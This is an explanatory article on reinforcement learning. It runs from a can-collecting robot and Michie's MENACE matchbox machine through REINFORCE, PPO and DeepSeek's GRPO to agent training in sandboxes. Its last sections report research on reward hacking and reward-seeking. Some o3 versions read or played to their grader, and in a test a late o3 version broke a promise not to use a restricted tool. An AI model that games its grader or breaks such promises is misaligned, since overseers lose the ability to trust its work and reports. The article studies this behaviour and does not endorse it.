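# Reinforcement learning by trial and error, and how it differs from learning from users' feedback

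## The reinforcement learning loop

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, receives a score, and adjusts its behavior to score higher next time. Many people believe that all AI products learn this way from everything their users do.

Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, defined the subject as the problem of an agent that has to "learn behavior through trial-and-error interactions with a dynamic environment". Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the standard textbook, defined it as "learning what to do" to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible, without being told which actions to take. Both definitions describe a problem to solve without specifying what has to change inside the machine, which causes a fair amount of confusion when the machine is a chatbot.

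### Once round the loop

A later chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, has an example that can illustrate all the terms, a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. The agent is the system that chooses the actions, and training changes it. In this example, the agent is only the part of the robot that makes the high-level decisions. The environment is everything outside the agent that responds to its actions. Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change at will as outside it, so even the robot's motors and battery belong to the environment, along with the corridor, the cans and the office workers.

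The state is the situation in which the agent has to choose. The can robot distinguishes two states, battery high and battery low. It can search for cans, wait in case someone brings one, or, when the battery is low, return to the charger. After each action it receives a reward, a number that training is meant to increase. The reward is 1 for each can, −3 if the battery dies and somebody has to rescue the robot, and 0 otherwise. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing, given as a probability for each action in each state. When its battery is low, a new robot might pick each of its three actions a third of the time.

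In one round, the battery is low and the agent happens to pick searching. The battery runs out halfway down the corridor, and someone carries the robot to the charger. The reward is −3, and the new state is a full battery. Training then lowers the probability of searching on a low battery, perhaps from 33% to 30%, and raises the probabilities of the other two actions to make up the difference. The next round starts from the new state with a slightly different policy, and the process repeats for thousands of rounds. The methods that Lambert describes for language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also make actions more likely after good outcomes and less likely after bad ones.

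A single reward is a poor guide, though, because the agent's goal is the total over time. That total is the return. In the usual version, later rewards count for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ (gamma) a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose a search yields three cans on average, a wait yields one, and half of all searches that start on a low battery end in a rescue. When the battery is low, the expected reward on the next step is then 0 for searching (three cans half the time, −3 the other half), 0 for recharging and 1 for waiting. An agent that looked only one step ahead would therefore keep waiting. Over two steps, recharging and then searching brings 0 + 3γ, while waiting twice brings 1 + γ, so recharging is better only if γ is above one half.

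The choice of γ therefore partly determines the agent's behaviour. Kaelbling and colleagues give a small example with three actions, in which a five-step total of reward, a discounted total and a long-run average each favour a different action. This choice mostly doesn't arise for language models that learn from human judgements. Lambert notes that practitioners set γ to 1 because they try to improve the whole answer rather than weigh its words one at a time.

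### Exploration, delay and the missing answer

An agent learns only about the actions it tries. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this difficulty with a player who has a fixed number of pulls in a room full of slot machines, each with unknown odds. If the player sticks with the machine that has paid best so far, they may never discover a better one. Continuing to sample the machines is called exploration, and it wastes pulls on bad ones. Exploration is worth more the longer the game will last.

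Chance makes learning slower. In a sample exchange from the same survey, an agent takes the same action in the same state twice, earns 7 the first time and 5 the second, and ends up in a different state each time. A single dead battery or lucky haul therefore can't prove whether searching on low charge is a mistake. Exploration also inconveniences people. In the office, a colleague has to carry the stranded robot. In a product, a user may get the option that the system currently rates lower.

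Rewards can also be delayed. The robot earned nothing when it recharged. It collected cans a step later, and the agent has to work out that the trip to the charger deserved some of the credit. In chess, the gap between a move and its reward can be dozens of moves. Sutton and Barto name delayed reward and trial-and-error search as the two features that most distinguish reinforcement learning.

They distinguish reinforcement learning mainly from supervised learning, in which somebody supplies the right answer with every example. To train the can robot this way, an engineer would have to write out a long list of situations and label each with the right action, such as "recharge" when the battery is low and nobody is about. Training would push the robot to reproduce the labels and extend them to situations not on the list. A reward carries much less information than a label, because it scores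 the action the agent took without showing whether another would have done better. A thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer has the same limitation, but a user who rewrites the answer supplies something closer to a label.

An advantage of learning from reward is that nobody has to know the right answer. Sutton and Barto point out that for problems involving interaction, people often cannot produce examples that are both correct and representative of every situation the agent will face. An agent that learns from reward can go beyond the examples, provided the reward is right. They advise designers to reward what they want done and let the agent work out how to do it.

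Designing the right reward is difficult. A system can earn a high reward in a way its designers did not want, which is called reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the score being a simplified stand-in for what people want, whether it comes from human raters, an AI judge or an automatic checker. In an example from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an office-cleaning robot is rewarded when it sees no mess, so it switches off its own vision.

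### Three changes that go by the name of learning

The can robot learns only by changing its stored probabilities. A language model, the text-generating program inside a chatbot, can store the effects of experience in more than one place.

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that it uses to turn input text into output. They change during training but not during ordinary use. The context is the text the model receives when it answers, including the conversation so far. If a user complains, the next answer may well be different because the complaint is now part of the context. Starting a new chat clears the context, as Willison, a software developer, explained in response to the idea that chatting with a model trains it.

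Some products have a memory feature, which stores notes about a user and adds them to the context of later conversations. The University of Sydney describes this as a trick, since the notes sit in a separate database and the model itself does not update.

In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) write the policy as π_θ(· | c), the probabilities of the possible outputs given weights θ and context c. Experience can therefore affect behaviour through θ or c, but stored notes can affect it only through c.

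They then compared the two routes. A small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, worked through 109 tasks in four settings, including bug reports for a single code library and faulty queries to a single database. The model was tested on each task before it could learn from it. It succeeded 28.8% of the time when nothing carried over between tasks. Replaying its earlier attempts in the context, without changing its weights, raised that to 49.4%, the largest gain from any one method. Adding reinforcement learning on the weights raised it to 51.6%.

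The last step looks small, but it also affected how the model worked. When the model relied on replayed attempts, it often skipped inspecting and checking the task in front of it, and training the weights helped restore those habits. These results show that a model can improve a great deal without any change to its weights, but they come from one small model on tasks with automatic graders, so they are limited evidence about ordinary conversation.

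*Learning on the Job* (2026) describes an agent that stored verdicts on its past work, and corrections that arrived later, in an external memory. With the model Mistral Large, and no change to its weights, the agent succeeded 2.6 times as often as a version that could only look things up in a fixed collection of documents. *Memento-Skills* (2026) reports that most language-model agents run with frozen weights because continual retraining is costly and complicated. It accepts that an agent's policy can change while its model stays the same.

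Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, define reinforcement learning broadly enough that this can count. On their definition, a system qualifies if it learns to achieve a goal by trial and error, whether it adapts through its weights, its context or any other means. A chatbot that drops a bad approach after a complaint has, in this broad sense, learned from its user, which makes the common belief harder to dismiss outright. But the change does not carry over to the next user.

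The three changes differ most in whom they affect. If the office robot were one of ten thousand that shared a policy, retraining that policy would change all of them. Adding a line to one robot's log, such as "cans pile up by the third-floor printer after lunch", would help only that robot. The line records a fact rather than a reward, like much of what chatbots store about people. A language model's weights are like the robots' shared policy in that one set serves millions of users, and *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the weights cannot distinguish between those users.

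They also differ in cost and permanence. Text in the context works on the next task, but space is limited and every extra page takes computation. Weights take up no context space, but changing them is expensive, and Mirtaheri and colleagues warn that an update that helps with one task can hurt others. A stored note is the easiest to undo, because someone can correct or delete it without retraining the model. *RADE* (2026) gives this as the main advantage of keeping memory outside the weights.

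### People in the loop

A person in the loop can be part of the environment, the source of the reward, or both. When the can-collecting robot waits and a colleague brings it a can, the colleague is part of the environment, just as the floor is. Sutton and Barto also suggest giving the robot a negative reward when somebody yells at it, which makes the person yelling the source of the reward.

People who supply rewards may also be judging different things. Silver and Sutton contrast an expert who assesses a cake recipe in advance, guessing at the consequences, with a user who has eaten the cake and reports whether it was tasty. They argue that rewards from experts limit the agent, because it cannot discover a strategy that the experts fail to appreciate, and that reports of consequences should lead to better help in the end. Their essay does not test this argument with an experiment. A report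 of one consequence may also miss others, since a delicious cake can be bad for the person eating it.

"It learns from human feedback" therefore leaves almost everything open. Four questions narrow it down, and they work as well for a machine made of matchboxes as for a coding assistant:

1. What gives the signal? It may be the rules of a game, an automatic checker, raters (people hired to compare or score outputs) or the users of a product, who can press a thumbs-up button or simply accept a suggestion and carry on.
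2. What does the signal judge? Matching a known answer is one thing, pleasing a reader at first glance is another, and a system can get better at the second while getting worse at the first.
3. What changes? It could be the weights, the context or a store of notes, and sometimes it is nothing at all.
4. How soon, and for whom? A change may show in the next message or months later in a new release, and it may reach one person or everybody who uses the product.

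## A matchbox machine that learned noughts and crosses

Donald Michie was a codebreaker during the Second World War, and he used to play chess with Alan Turing at the pub and discuss how a computmight play it. By 1960 he was lecturing in surgical science at the University of Edinburgh and wanted to study machines that learn. According to Brooks in *Machine Learning Explained*, Michie built his machine out of matchboxes because surgical scientists had little chance of getting to use a computer.

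The machine played noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). Michie named it MENACE, for Matchbox Educable Noughts And Crosses Engine, and first described it in print in 1961. *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (Michie, 1963) sets out its rules in full.

### Boxes and beads

MENACE always played first, as noughts. Every position it could face had its own matchbox, with a drawing of the board on the front and coloured beads inside. Each colour stood for a square where the machine could move. To get a move, Michie found the box that matched the board, shook it and tilted it forward. A V-shaped partition caught one bead at the front, and the bead's colour gave the move. He left the box open until the game was over.

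The beads in a box are therefore a policy that anyone can read by counting them. If a third of the beads are gold, the machine has a one-in-three chance of playing the gold square.

By Brooks's count, the machine would have needed 2,201 boxes to have one for every position. But rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the problem, so Michie used one box for as many as eight boards. Sources differ on how many boxes that left, though the difference doesn't affect how the machine learned. Michie reported 287, then wrote 288 in a later paper. Brooks counts 304 (1 for the first move, 12 for the second, 108 for the third and 183 for the fourth), and all the rebuilt versions Brooks found also have 304.

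After the machine won, Michie added three beads of the chosen colour to each open box. After a draw, he added one to each. After a loss, he took the chosen bead away from each.

The opening box shows how this changes the probabilities. Symmetry reduces the nine squares to three real choices (corner, edge and centre), and the box started with four beads for each, giving each a 33% chance. If the machine opens in the centre and wins, the centre then has 7 beads out of 15, or 47%, and the other two moves drop to 27% each. If it later opens in the centre again and loses, with no other change to the box in between, the centre has 6 beads out of 14, or 43%.

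### Credit and blame

The centre is a sound opening, but if the machine lost that second game because it failed to block a row on its last move, the opening lost a bead for that later mistake. The credit assignment problem is deciding which earlier moves to credit or blame, as the can robot had to do with its trip to the charger. It affects won games too, where bad moves gain beads along with the good ones. Oliver Child, who rebuilt the machine and wrote about it in Chalkdust's *Menace*, trained a simulated version against an opponent that moved at random. The opponent often failed to block, so the machine won with poor moves, and those moves became more likely. When Child then played against it, some of its moves made no sense.

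Michie's partial remedy was to make late moves easier to change than early ones, because a late move is more likely to have decided the game. The boxes for the machine's first move started with four beads of each colour, those for its second with three, then two, then one. A loss therefore cuts the chance of playing the same opening again from 33% to 27%, but in a last-move box with one bead for each of three moves, it removes the losing move.

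When Michie later got time on a Pegasus 2 computer, he had the program count back from the end of the game and make weaker changes to moves further from the finish. He reasoned that a defeat in five moves is stronger evidence against an opening than a defeat in eight.

Neither scheme identifies which move was at fault, so the machine relies on repetition. Suppose that games opened in the centre end in 50% wins, 20% draws and 30% losses, and games opened on an edge in 40%, 20% and 40%. The centre then gains 1.4 beads per game on average and the edge 1.0. This gap of 0.4 beads is small compared with the effect of a single game, which can change the count by anything from −1 to +3. It would take roughly 150 games with each opening for the gap to reach twice its standard error. That estimate is for the first box, which comes up in every game, whereas most of the others come up rarely.

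A machine that learns faster can also get stuck with wrong early conclusions. In the first computer runs, Michie made the changes too strong, and the program "jumped to premature conclusions" that it never fully lost. The matchboxes had the same problem. Four early losses with the centre would remove its last bead, and the machine could never open there again to find out that the move was fine. Scroggs (2015), in *MENACE*, explains that an empty box counts as a resignation, and against a skilled opponent even the opening box can run out. By Brooks's figures, an untrained machine draws 24% of its games against a perfect player and loses the rest, so it loses about half a bead per game on average. At that rate its twelve opening beads would last some 23 games. Child had this problem and put more beads in the box, but the machine then took longer to learn.

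### The tournament

Michie played 220 games against the machine over two days, according to Gardner's (1962) *Scientific American* column, *How to build a game-learning machine and then teach it to play*. Scroggs puts the playing time at 16 hours, or a little over four minutes a game. Michie won easily at first. The machine was soon opening only in the corner, and after the twentieth game it drew consistently. Michie then tried unsound moves, hoping to reach positions where the machine was still weak. This worked until the beads in those boxes had changed too. He gave up after losing eight games out of ten.

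Gardner's conclusion that MENACE had become "a master player" is generous. Two competent players always draw at noughts and crosses, so Michie could lose only by making mistakes, and by then he was making them on purpose. Neither Brooks nor the others whose simulations he had seen could get a simulated MENACE to play nearly as well after 220 games. Brooks suspects that Michie first trained the machine with carefully chosen games and then played fairly randomly himself. The tournament shows that the beads quickly changed how the machine played, but it is weak evidence of how good the machine was against anyone else.

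### A person in the environment

Michie was the machine's opponent throughout, so a person made up most of its environment. But he had no way to tell it whether he found a move clever or clumsy. The beads changed only at the end of a game, and the change depended only on who, if anyone, had three in a row.

To make this clearer, Brooks divides the human work between two imaginary people. Alan opens boxes and draws beads by following a printed table. Donald plays the crosses and, when the game is over, hands Alan one of three letters, for win, draw or loss, which is the only feedback Alan needs. A paid rater in Donald's place could have taken a bead away for an ugly move in a game the machine went on to win, and the machine would then have learned something about the rater's taste.

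Michie did use his own judgement before play started, when he decided what each result was worth. For the tournament he considered a draw good and a win exceptionally good, so he rewarded a draw with one bead and a win with three. If a draw had earned no bead, training would have put less weight on safe play.

How he played also affected what the machine learned. Brooks trained simulated machines from scratch for 4,000 games each, against three different opponents, then stopped the learning and tested each machine against all three. The "careless expert" in the table below plays perfectly except that a quarter of its moves are random. Each entry gives the machine's wins, draws and losses in percent.

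| Trained against | Tested against random player | Tested against perfect player | Tested against careless expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 59 / 13 / 28 | 0 / 24 / 76 | 27 / 19 / 53 |
| Random player | 86 / 8 / 6 | 0 / 28 / 72 | 50 / 20 / 30 |
| Perfect player | 71 / 15 / 14 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 38 / 48 / 14 |
| Careless expert | 90 / 8 / 2 | 0 / 99 / 1 | 56 / 42 / 2 |

The machine that trained against the perfect player learned to draw every game with it. But it had never won a game in training, so it was poor at exploiting other people's mistakes. The careless expert was the best teacher, because it punished most errors and still left openings for a win. The reward rule was the same in all three cases, but each opponent produced a machine that played differently. So a person can have a large effect on what a machine learns just by playing against it, without judging its play.

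MENACE's learning signal came from the rules of the game and depended only on the final result. Before the next game began, the signal changed the beads, which were the machine's whole policy, so whoever played next would have faced the updated machine.

### From beads to weights

Each box learns separately. If one box comes to favour completing a diagonal, that doesn't help the others, because nothing in the machine represents "three in a row". Brooks tested a player that completed a row if it could, otherwise blocked its opponent's row if it could, and otherwise moved at random. It won 86% of its games against a purely random opponent, the same as MENACE after 4,000 games of practice against that opponent.

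Separate boxes are also hopeless for chess, which has far too many positions. Larger systems use a neural network instead, a formula with many adjustable weights that turns any position into a probability for each move. Changing one weight shifts the probabilities in many positions at once, so the network can carry a lesson from one position to another. It also means that there is no single bead to add. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what to do to the weights instead. In modern notation the rule is:

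θ ← θ + α (r − b) ∇_θ log π_θ(a | s)

- θ (theta) stands for the weights and π_θ for the policy, as before. The arrow means "replace the old weights with".
- π_θ(a | s) is the probability that the policy gave to the chosen action, a, in the situation s, and log is the natural logarithm.
- ∇_θ, the gradient, is a list of slopes with one entry per weight. Each entry is the rate at which log π_θ(a | s) rises as that weight increases.
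- r is the reward.
- b is the baseline, a number to compare the reward with. It can be zero.
- α (alpha) is the step size, a small positive number that controls how far the weights move.

Williams named the family of rules REINFORCE, after "REward Increment", "Nonnegative Factor", "Offset Reinforcement" and "Characteristic Eligibility". The last three are α, r − b and the gradient. The update makes the action more likely if r − b is positive and less likely if it is negative. People now call this and related methods policy gradient methods.

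Take the smallest possible case, a policy with two actions, A and B, and one weight for each, h_A and h_B. The softmax formula, which lecture slides from McGill University (2022) give for this kind of policy, turns the weights into probabilities:

π(A) = e^(h_A) / (e^(h_A) + e^(h_B))

Both weights, h_A and h_B, start at zero, so each action has a 50% chance. The agent picks A and receives a reward of 1. The step size is 0.2 and the baseline is zero. With softmax, the slope of log π(A) is 1 − π(A) = 0.5 for A's weight and −π(B) = −0.5 for B's. So h_A goes up by 0.2 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.1, and h_B goes down by 0.1. The new probability of A is e^0.1 / (e^0.1 + e^−0.1), or about 55%.

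A reward of −1 would have lowered A to 45%, and a reward of 0 would have left it unchanged. If A had started at 90%, the same reward of 1 would have raised it only to 90.4%.

The logarithm corrects for how often each action is chosen. An action with a 90% chance comes up nine times as often as one with a 10% chance, so it gets nine times as many updates. The slope of the logarithm of a probability is the slope of the probability divided by the probability itself, and this division cancels the advantage.

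Williams proved that the average update moves the weights in a direction that increases the expected reward. Any single update can still be wrong, just as a single lost game can remove a bead from a good opening. The proof also doesn't guarantee finding the best possible policy, because the average update only points uphill from the current one.

The rule doesn't solve credit assignment either. For tasks with a single reward at the end, Williams added up the gradients for all the steps and multiplied the sum by that reward, so every move in a lost game again shares the blame. Some of the methods Lambert describes for language models likewise give a whole answer one score and apply it to every token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer.

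### The baseline

A reward means little without something to compare it with. An untrained MENACE beats a random opponent 59% of the time, so by Brooks's figures it gains about 1.6 beads per box in an average game. Almost any move gains beads under those conditions, and good moves become more likely to be chosen only because they gain beads faster.

Michie noticed the problem and changed the computer program. He wrote that a draw should count as a reward if the program had usually been losing, and as a punishment if it had usually been winning. The new version compared each result with a running average of past results that gave more weight to recent games. That average is b in Williams's formula.

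In the two-action policy, suppose that A always gives a reward of 1 and B always gives 0.8, and that each still has a 50% chance of being chosen. Without a baseline, trying A raises h_A by 0.1 and trying B lowers it by 0.08. The average is a rise of 0.01, which is in the right direction, but the individual steps are eight to ten times larger and point opposite ways. Now set b to 0.9, the average reward. Trying A gives 0.1 more than average, which raises h_A by 0.01. Trying B gives 0.1 less than average, which makes B less likely and so also raises h_A by 0.01. The average update is still 0.01, but the noise is gone because both actions now produce the same update.

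In real problems, the same action can earn different rewards on different occasions. Lambert shows that a baseline still leaves the average update unchanged, provided that it doesn't depend on the action just taken. This is because the probabilities of all the actions must add up to 1, so pushing every action up by the same amount cancels out. Williams's mathematics gave no reason to prefer one baseline over another, though he reported a general belief that comparing rewards with past experience works better. Newer methods for language models often use the average score of several answers to the same question as the baseline.

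### Why the data has to be fresh

The calculation above assumed that the agent tried A and B equally often, as its current policy would. Data that the current policy produced is called on-policy, and any other data, including data from an older version of the same policy, is called off-policy. Treating off-policy data as if it were on-policy can change the weights in the wrong direction.

Suppose the policy now picks each action half the time, but the records come from an older version that picked B nine times out of ten. The rewards are still 1 for A and 0.8 for B, and there is no baseline. One record in ten raises h_A by 0.1, and the other nine lower it by 0.08 each, so h_A falls by an average of 0.062 per record. The update makes A less likely, even though A is the better action, only because B appears so often in the records.

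The standard correction weights each record by the action's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. A's records then count 5 times (0.5 / 0.1) and B's about 0.56 times (0.5 / 0.9), which brings the average back to a rise of 0.01. The correction gets less reliable as the two policies become more different, because a few records with very large weights can dominate the result. It can't help with an action that the old policy never tried.

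Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a method that Lambert describes, uses slightly old data in this way. It collects a batch with one version of the policy and makes several updates from it, limiting the ratio's effect once the ratio leaves a narrow range around 1. Then it collects a new batch.

MENACE never had this difficulty, because Michie updated the beads after every game and played the next game with the updated boxes. But a company with a product has to keep releasing the newest version to users to get fresh data. At least one coding assistant completes that cycle in hours.

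### Self-play

A program can generate unlimited fresh data without a human opponent by playing both sides of a game. Michie's Pegasus program did this at about a game a second, and when both sides learned, both were close to expert standard after a few hundred games. According to IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve*, a team led by Gerald Tesauro at IBM applied the idea to backgammon in the early 1990s with TD-Gammon. Backgammon has around 10^20 positions, so TD-Gammon used a neural network instead of boxes, and it came to rival the best human players. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, started with only the rules of chess, shogi and Go, played millions of games against itself and beat the leading program in each. TD-Gammon learned to predict who would win from a given position, and AlphaZero learned that as well as which moves a look-ahead search would prefer, so neither used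 Williams's rule as it stands. Both still used Michie's reward, the result of the game, and trained without a human opponent.

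## A language model rewarded by an answer checker

A program can check the answers to many mathematics problems by comparing them with known answers, just as it can check who won a game of chess. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used such checks to train a language model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by trial and error, without users or raters. *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version of the company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), that September.

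### One answer as one move

DeepSeek started from a base model, which had learned to continue text but not to hold a conversation. Developers usually train such a model on worked examples before they begin reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped that step because it suspected human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model tried. It gave the model only a short template with instructions to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between its own pair of markers.

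The state here is the question plus whatever the model has written so far. Each token is strictly an action, but the environment doesn't respond until the answer is finished, so it is simpler to treat the whole response as a single action. The environment consists mainly of a supply of questions and a program that checks the answers. For mathematics, the model has to put its final answer in a set place, such as a box, so the program can find it and compare it with the known answer. For programming problems, the program runs the model's code against prepared tests. The reward is a score for correctness plus a score for using the markers properly, weighted equally.

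Nothing scores the reasoning itself, so a solution with two mistakes that cancel out earns the same reward as one with no mistakes, just as MENACE's poor moves gained beads in games it won. DeepSeek didn't train a second model to grade the reasoning because it had seen models learn to exploit such graders in long training runs.

### GRPO, step by step

DeepSeek's algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It is a cheaper relative of PPO, and its main idea is to compare each answer with other answers to the same question:

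1. The current model writes a group of answers to one question. DeepSeek used 16. The model picks its words partly at random, so the answers differ.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how far apart the rewards are. This gives the answer's advantage.
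4. The algorithm updates the weights by the policy gradient from the matchbox section, with the advantage in place of r − b, so above-average answers become more likely.
5. The updated model moves on to new questions.

In symbols, the advantage of answer i is:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose the model writes eight answers to one problem, all properly formatted, and two are correct. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433, or −0.58. Training therefore pushes the probability of each correct answer up strongly and that of each wrong answer down more weakly.

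The same sum for other results shows how the size of the push depends on the model's success rate:

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

GRPO gives a rare success far more weight than a routine one, whereas MENACE gained three beads for any win, however easy. If all eight answers to a question are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. The questions therefore have to match the model's ability. If it solves a problem once in a hundred tries, a group of 16 answers has only about a 15% chance of containing a success, and without one the model learns nothing from the group.

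The full formula also restrains each update, as PPO does. For every answer, the algorithm tries to increase:

min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − β D

- ρ_i (rho) is the answer's new probability divided by its old one, the same ratio as in PPO.
- "clip" holds that ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε.
- D measures how far the model has drifted from a saved reference copy, and β sets the penalty for drifting.

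With ε at 0.2, a correct answer from the example stops contributing once it has become 1.2 times as likely, because its term stays at 1.2 × 1.73 however much further the probability rises. A wrong answer stops contributing once its probability has dropped by a fifth. For R1, the model that followed R1-Zero, DeepSeek set ε much higher, to 10, in the first stage of reinforcement learning, so the upper limit applied only once an answer had become 11 times as likely, and the lower limit never applied. DeepSeek found that a lower ε discarded the learning signal from many tokens, while a higher one risked making training unstable. It also kept the drift penalty mild by setting β to 0.001 and replacing the reference copy with the latest model every 400 updates.

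R1-Zero learned from answers written by its current version or a slightly older one. DeepSeek had the model generate 8,192 answers at a time, split them into 16 batches, and updated the model once on each batch. By the last batch, the model was 15 updates newer than the version that had written the answers. Over 10,400 updates, R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million of its own answers.

All of this happened on DeepSeek's computers before release. Each update changed the weights, and everyone who downloaded the finished model got the same final weights.

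### What the checker taught it

DeepSeek tracked R1-Zero's progress on the 2024 papers of the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students in which every answer is a whole number. The model got 15.6% of the problems right on a single try at the start of training and 77.9% by the end. Taking its most common answer over several tries raised the final score to 86.7%, well above that of the average human competitor.

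By late 2026 the strongest models had largely solved competition tests of this kind, so scores on them do little to show which model is better. The experiment still matters because the cause of the improvement is easy to identify. DeepSeek gave the model no worked solutions during this training, so the improvement came from the checker's grading of the model's own attempts.

The responses also got much longer. The model increasingly rechecked its steps and tried other approaches, and at one point in training the word "wait" suddenly became more common in its reasoning. The reward didn't depend on length or rechecking, but longer, more careful attempts presumably reached the right answer more often, so GRPO made them more likely. Part of the gain in accuracy also depended on a manual change. After 8,200 updates, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, and accuracy jumped.

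The starting score of 15.6% also matters because it shows that the base model could already solve some of these problems, so training had successes to reinforce. If the model had never solved one, the same checker would have had no correct answers to reward.

### From answers to actions

A mathematics problem ends when the model writes its answer, but fixing a bug in a large program takes many steps, each of which depends on the result of the last. To train a model for this kind of task, developers put it in a sandbox, a simulated computer sealed off from real systems. The model issues a command, such as opening a file or running a test, and the computer's output is added to the context before the model chooses its next command. When the model stops, a checker examines the result, for example by running tests on the repaired program. One complete attempt, from the task to the checker's verdict,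 is called a rollout.

The environment now responds to every action, as the office did when the robot collected cans. Credit assignment gets harder because a single reward may apply to a hundred commands, even if some were pointless and one determined the result.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American company Reflection AI, describes the training of Beam, a language model with 501 billion weights, which anyone can download. The training tasks covered software engineering, work in a command-line terminal, mathematics and science, web search and professional office work. Over four weeks, on 10,500 processors, the model produced more than 100 million rollouts, about 19 times the number of answers that R1-Zero learned from. Reflection reports that the model kept improving throughout training, with no sign of a plateau.

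The run was also fully asynchronous. Some machines kept generating rollouts while others updated the weights, so thousands of processors did not have to wait for the slowest rollout to finish. However, the model that produced a long rollout may be out of date by the time the rollout is checked.

People who build such systems disagree about how far the resulting skill carries over to real work. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra thought it unlikely that models would become extremely good at every task people turn into a training environment but disappoint at other tasks, because this training already generalizes to some extent. John Schulman, who led the work on human feedback behind ChatGPT, put more weight on cases where models have poor judgement or cannot check their own work. Schulman said that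 new models impress people and then start "to feel dumb after a month or so".

### Learning about the grader

A simulated computer gives a model new ways to earn its reward. If the grading program is on the same machine, the model can look for it and read it. Some intermediate versions of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, often did this.

In such cases, the training may have taught the model to do the task, or to work out what the grader checks and deliver that. The research organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI studied this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). They define reward-seeking as behaviour that depends on what the model believes its grader rewards. In one example, a version of o3 had to produce a random odd number, but a stray block of data next to the request described a grader that rewarded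 even numbers, and the model answered 4.

Reward-seeking is different from reward hacking. A model can hack by rote, for instance by always marking difficult tests to be skipped, without any representation of a grader. A reward-seeking model can behave well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards what users want, a model trying to satisfy the grader acts the same as one trying to satisfy its users.

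Højmark and colleagues therefore created cases in which the grader rewarded one thing and users preferred another. They took versions of o3 from different stages of one training run, made two copies of each, and trained the copies further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader rewarded a compact way of writing lists in Python, while users preferred ordinary loops. In the other copy's documents, the two were reversed. Both copies then did the same programming tasks. If the first copy used the compact form 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour.

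The documents had to cover both the grader and the users. If the researchers had taught the model only that the grader likes loops, it might have concluded that users like loops too, and used them for the users' sake. Putting the facts in the prompt instead would have been less reliable, because a capable model may recognise the set-up as a test.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, covers three such choices of style and 14 sets of coding tasks. When the documents described a conflict between the grader and either users or OpenAI's leadership, later versions of o3 followed the grader's preference more, on average, than earlier versions did. When the conflict was between users and the leadership, the gap between the two hardly changed during training.

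They then ran a test that matters more than style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but the task then turned out to require it. The documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who valued honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
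|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 9% is more informative than the 87%, because the late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it had seen any documents. The 9% shows that the model could keep its promise and mostly did once it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, whereas it mostly broke its promise when only the leadership valued honesty.

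The researchers also tested the method on copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which of the three each copy had been trained to please. Another copy, which Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests, had a gap of 86 points in the grader's favour, compared with 33 for the original model.

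The results come from coding tasks and from versions of o3 that had no safety training, so they don't describe the product that people used. Højmark and colleagues also could not rule out that some unnoticed difference between the sets of documents favoured one party. In December 2026 vigji, in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its training with automatic checkers, and found no such effect. That was one person's course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it is a reason not to assume that every model trained by a checker ends up this way.

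*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026) examines why this might happen in some training runs and not others. Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research developed a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training, and tested it on a range of models and training set-ups.

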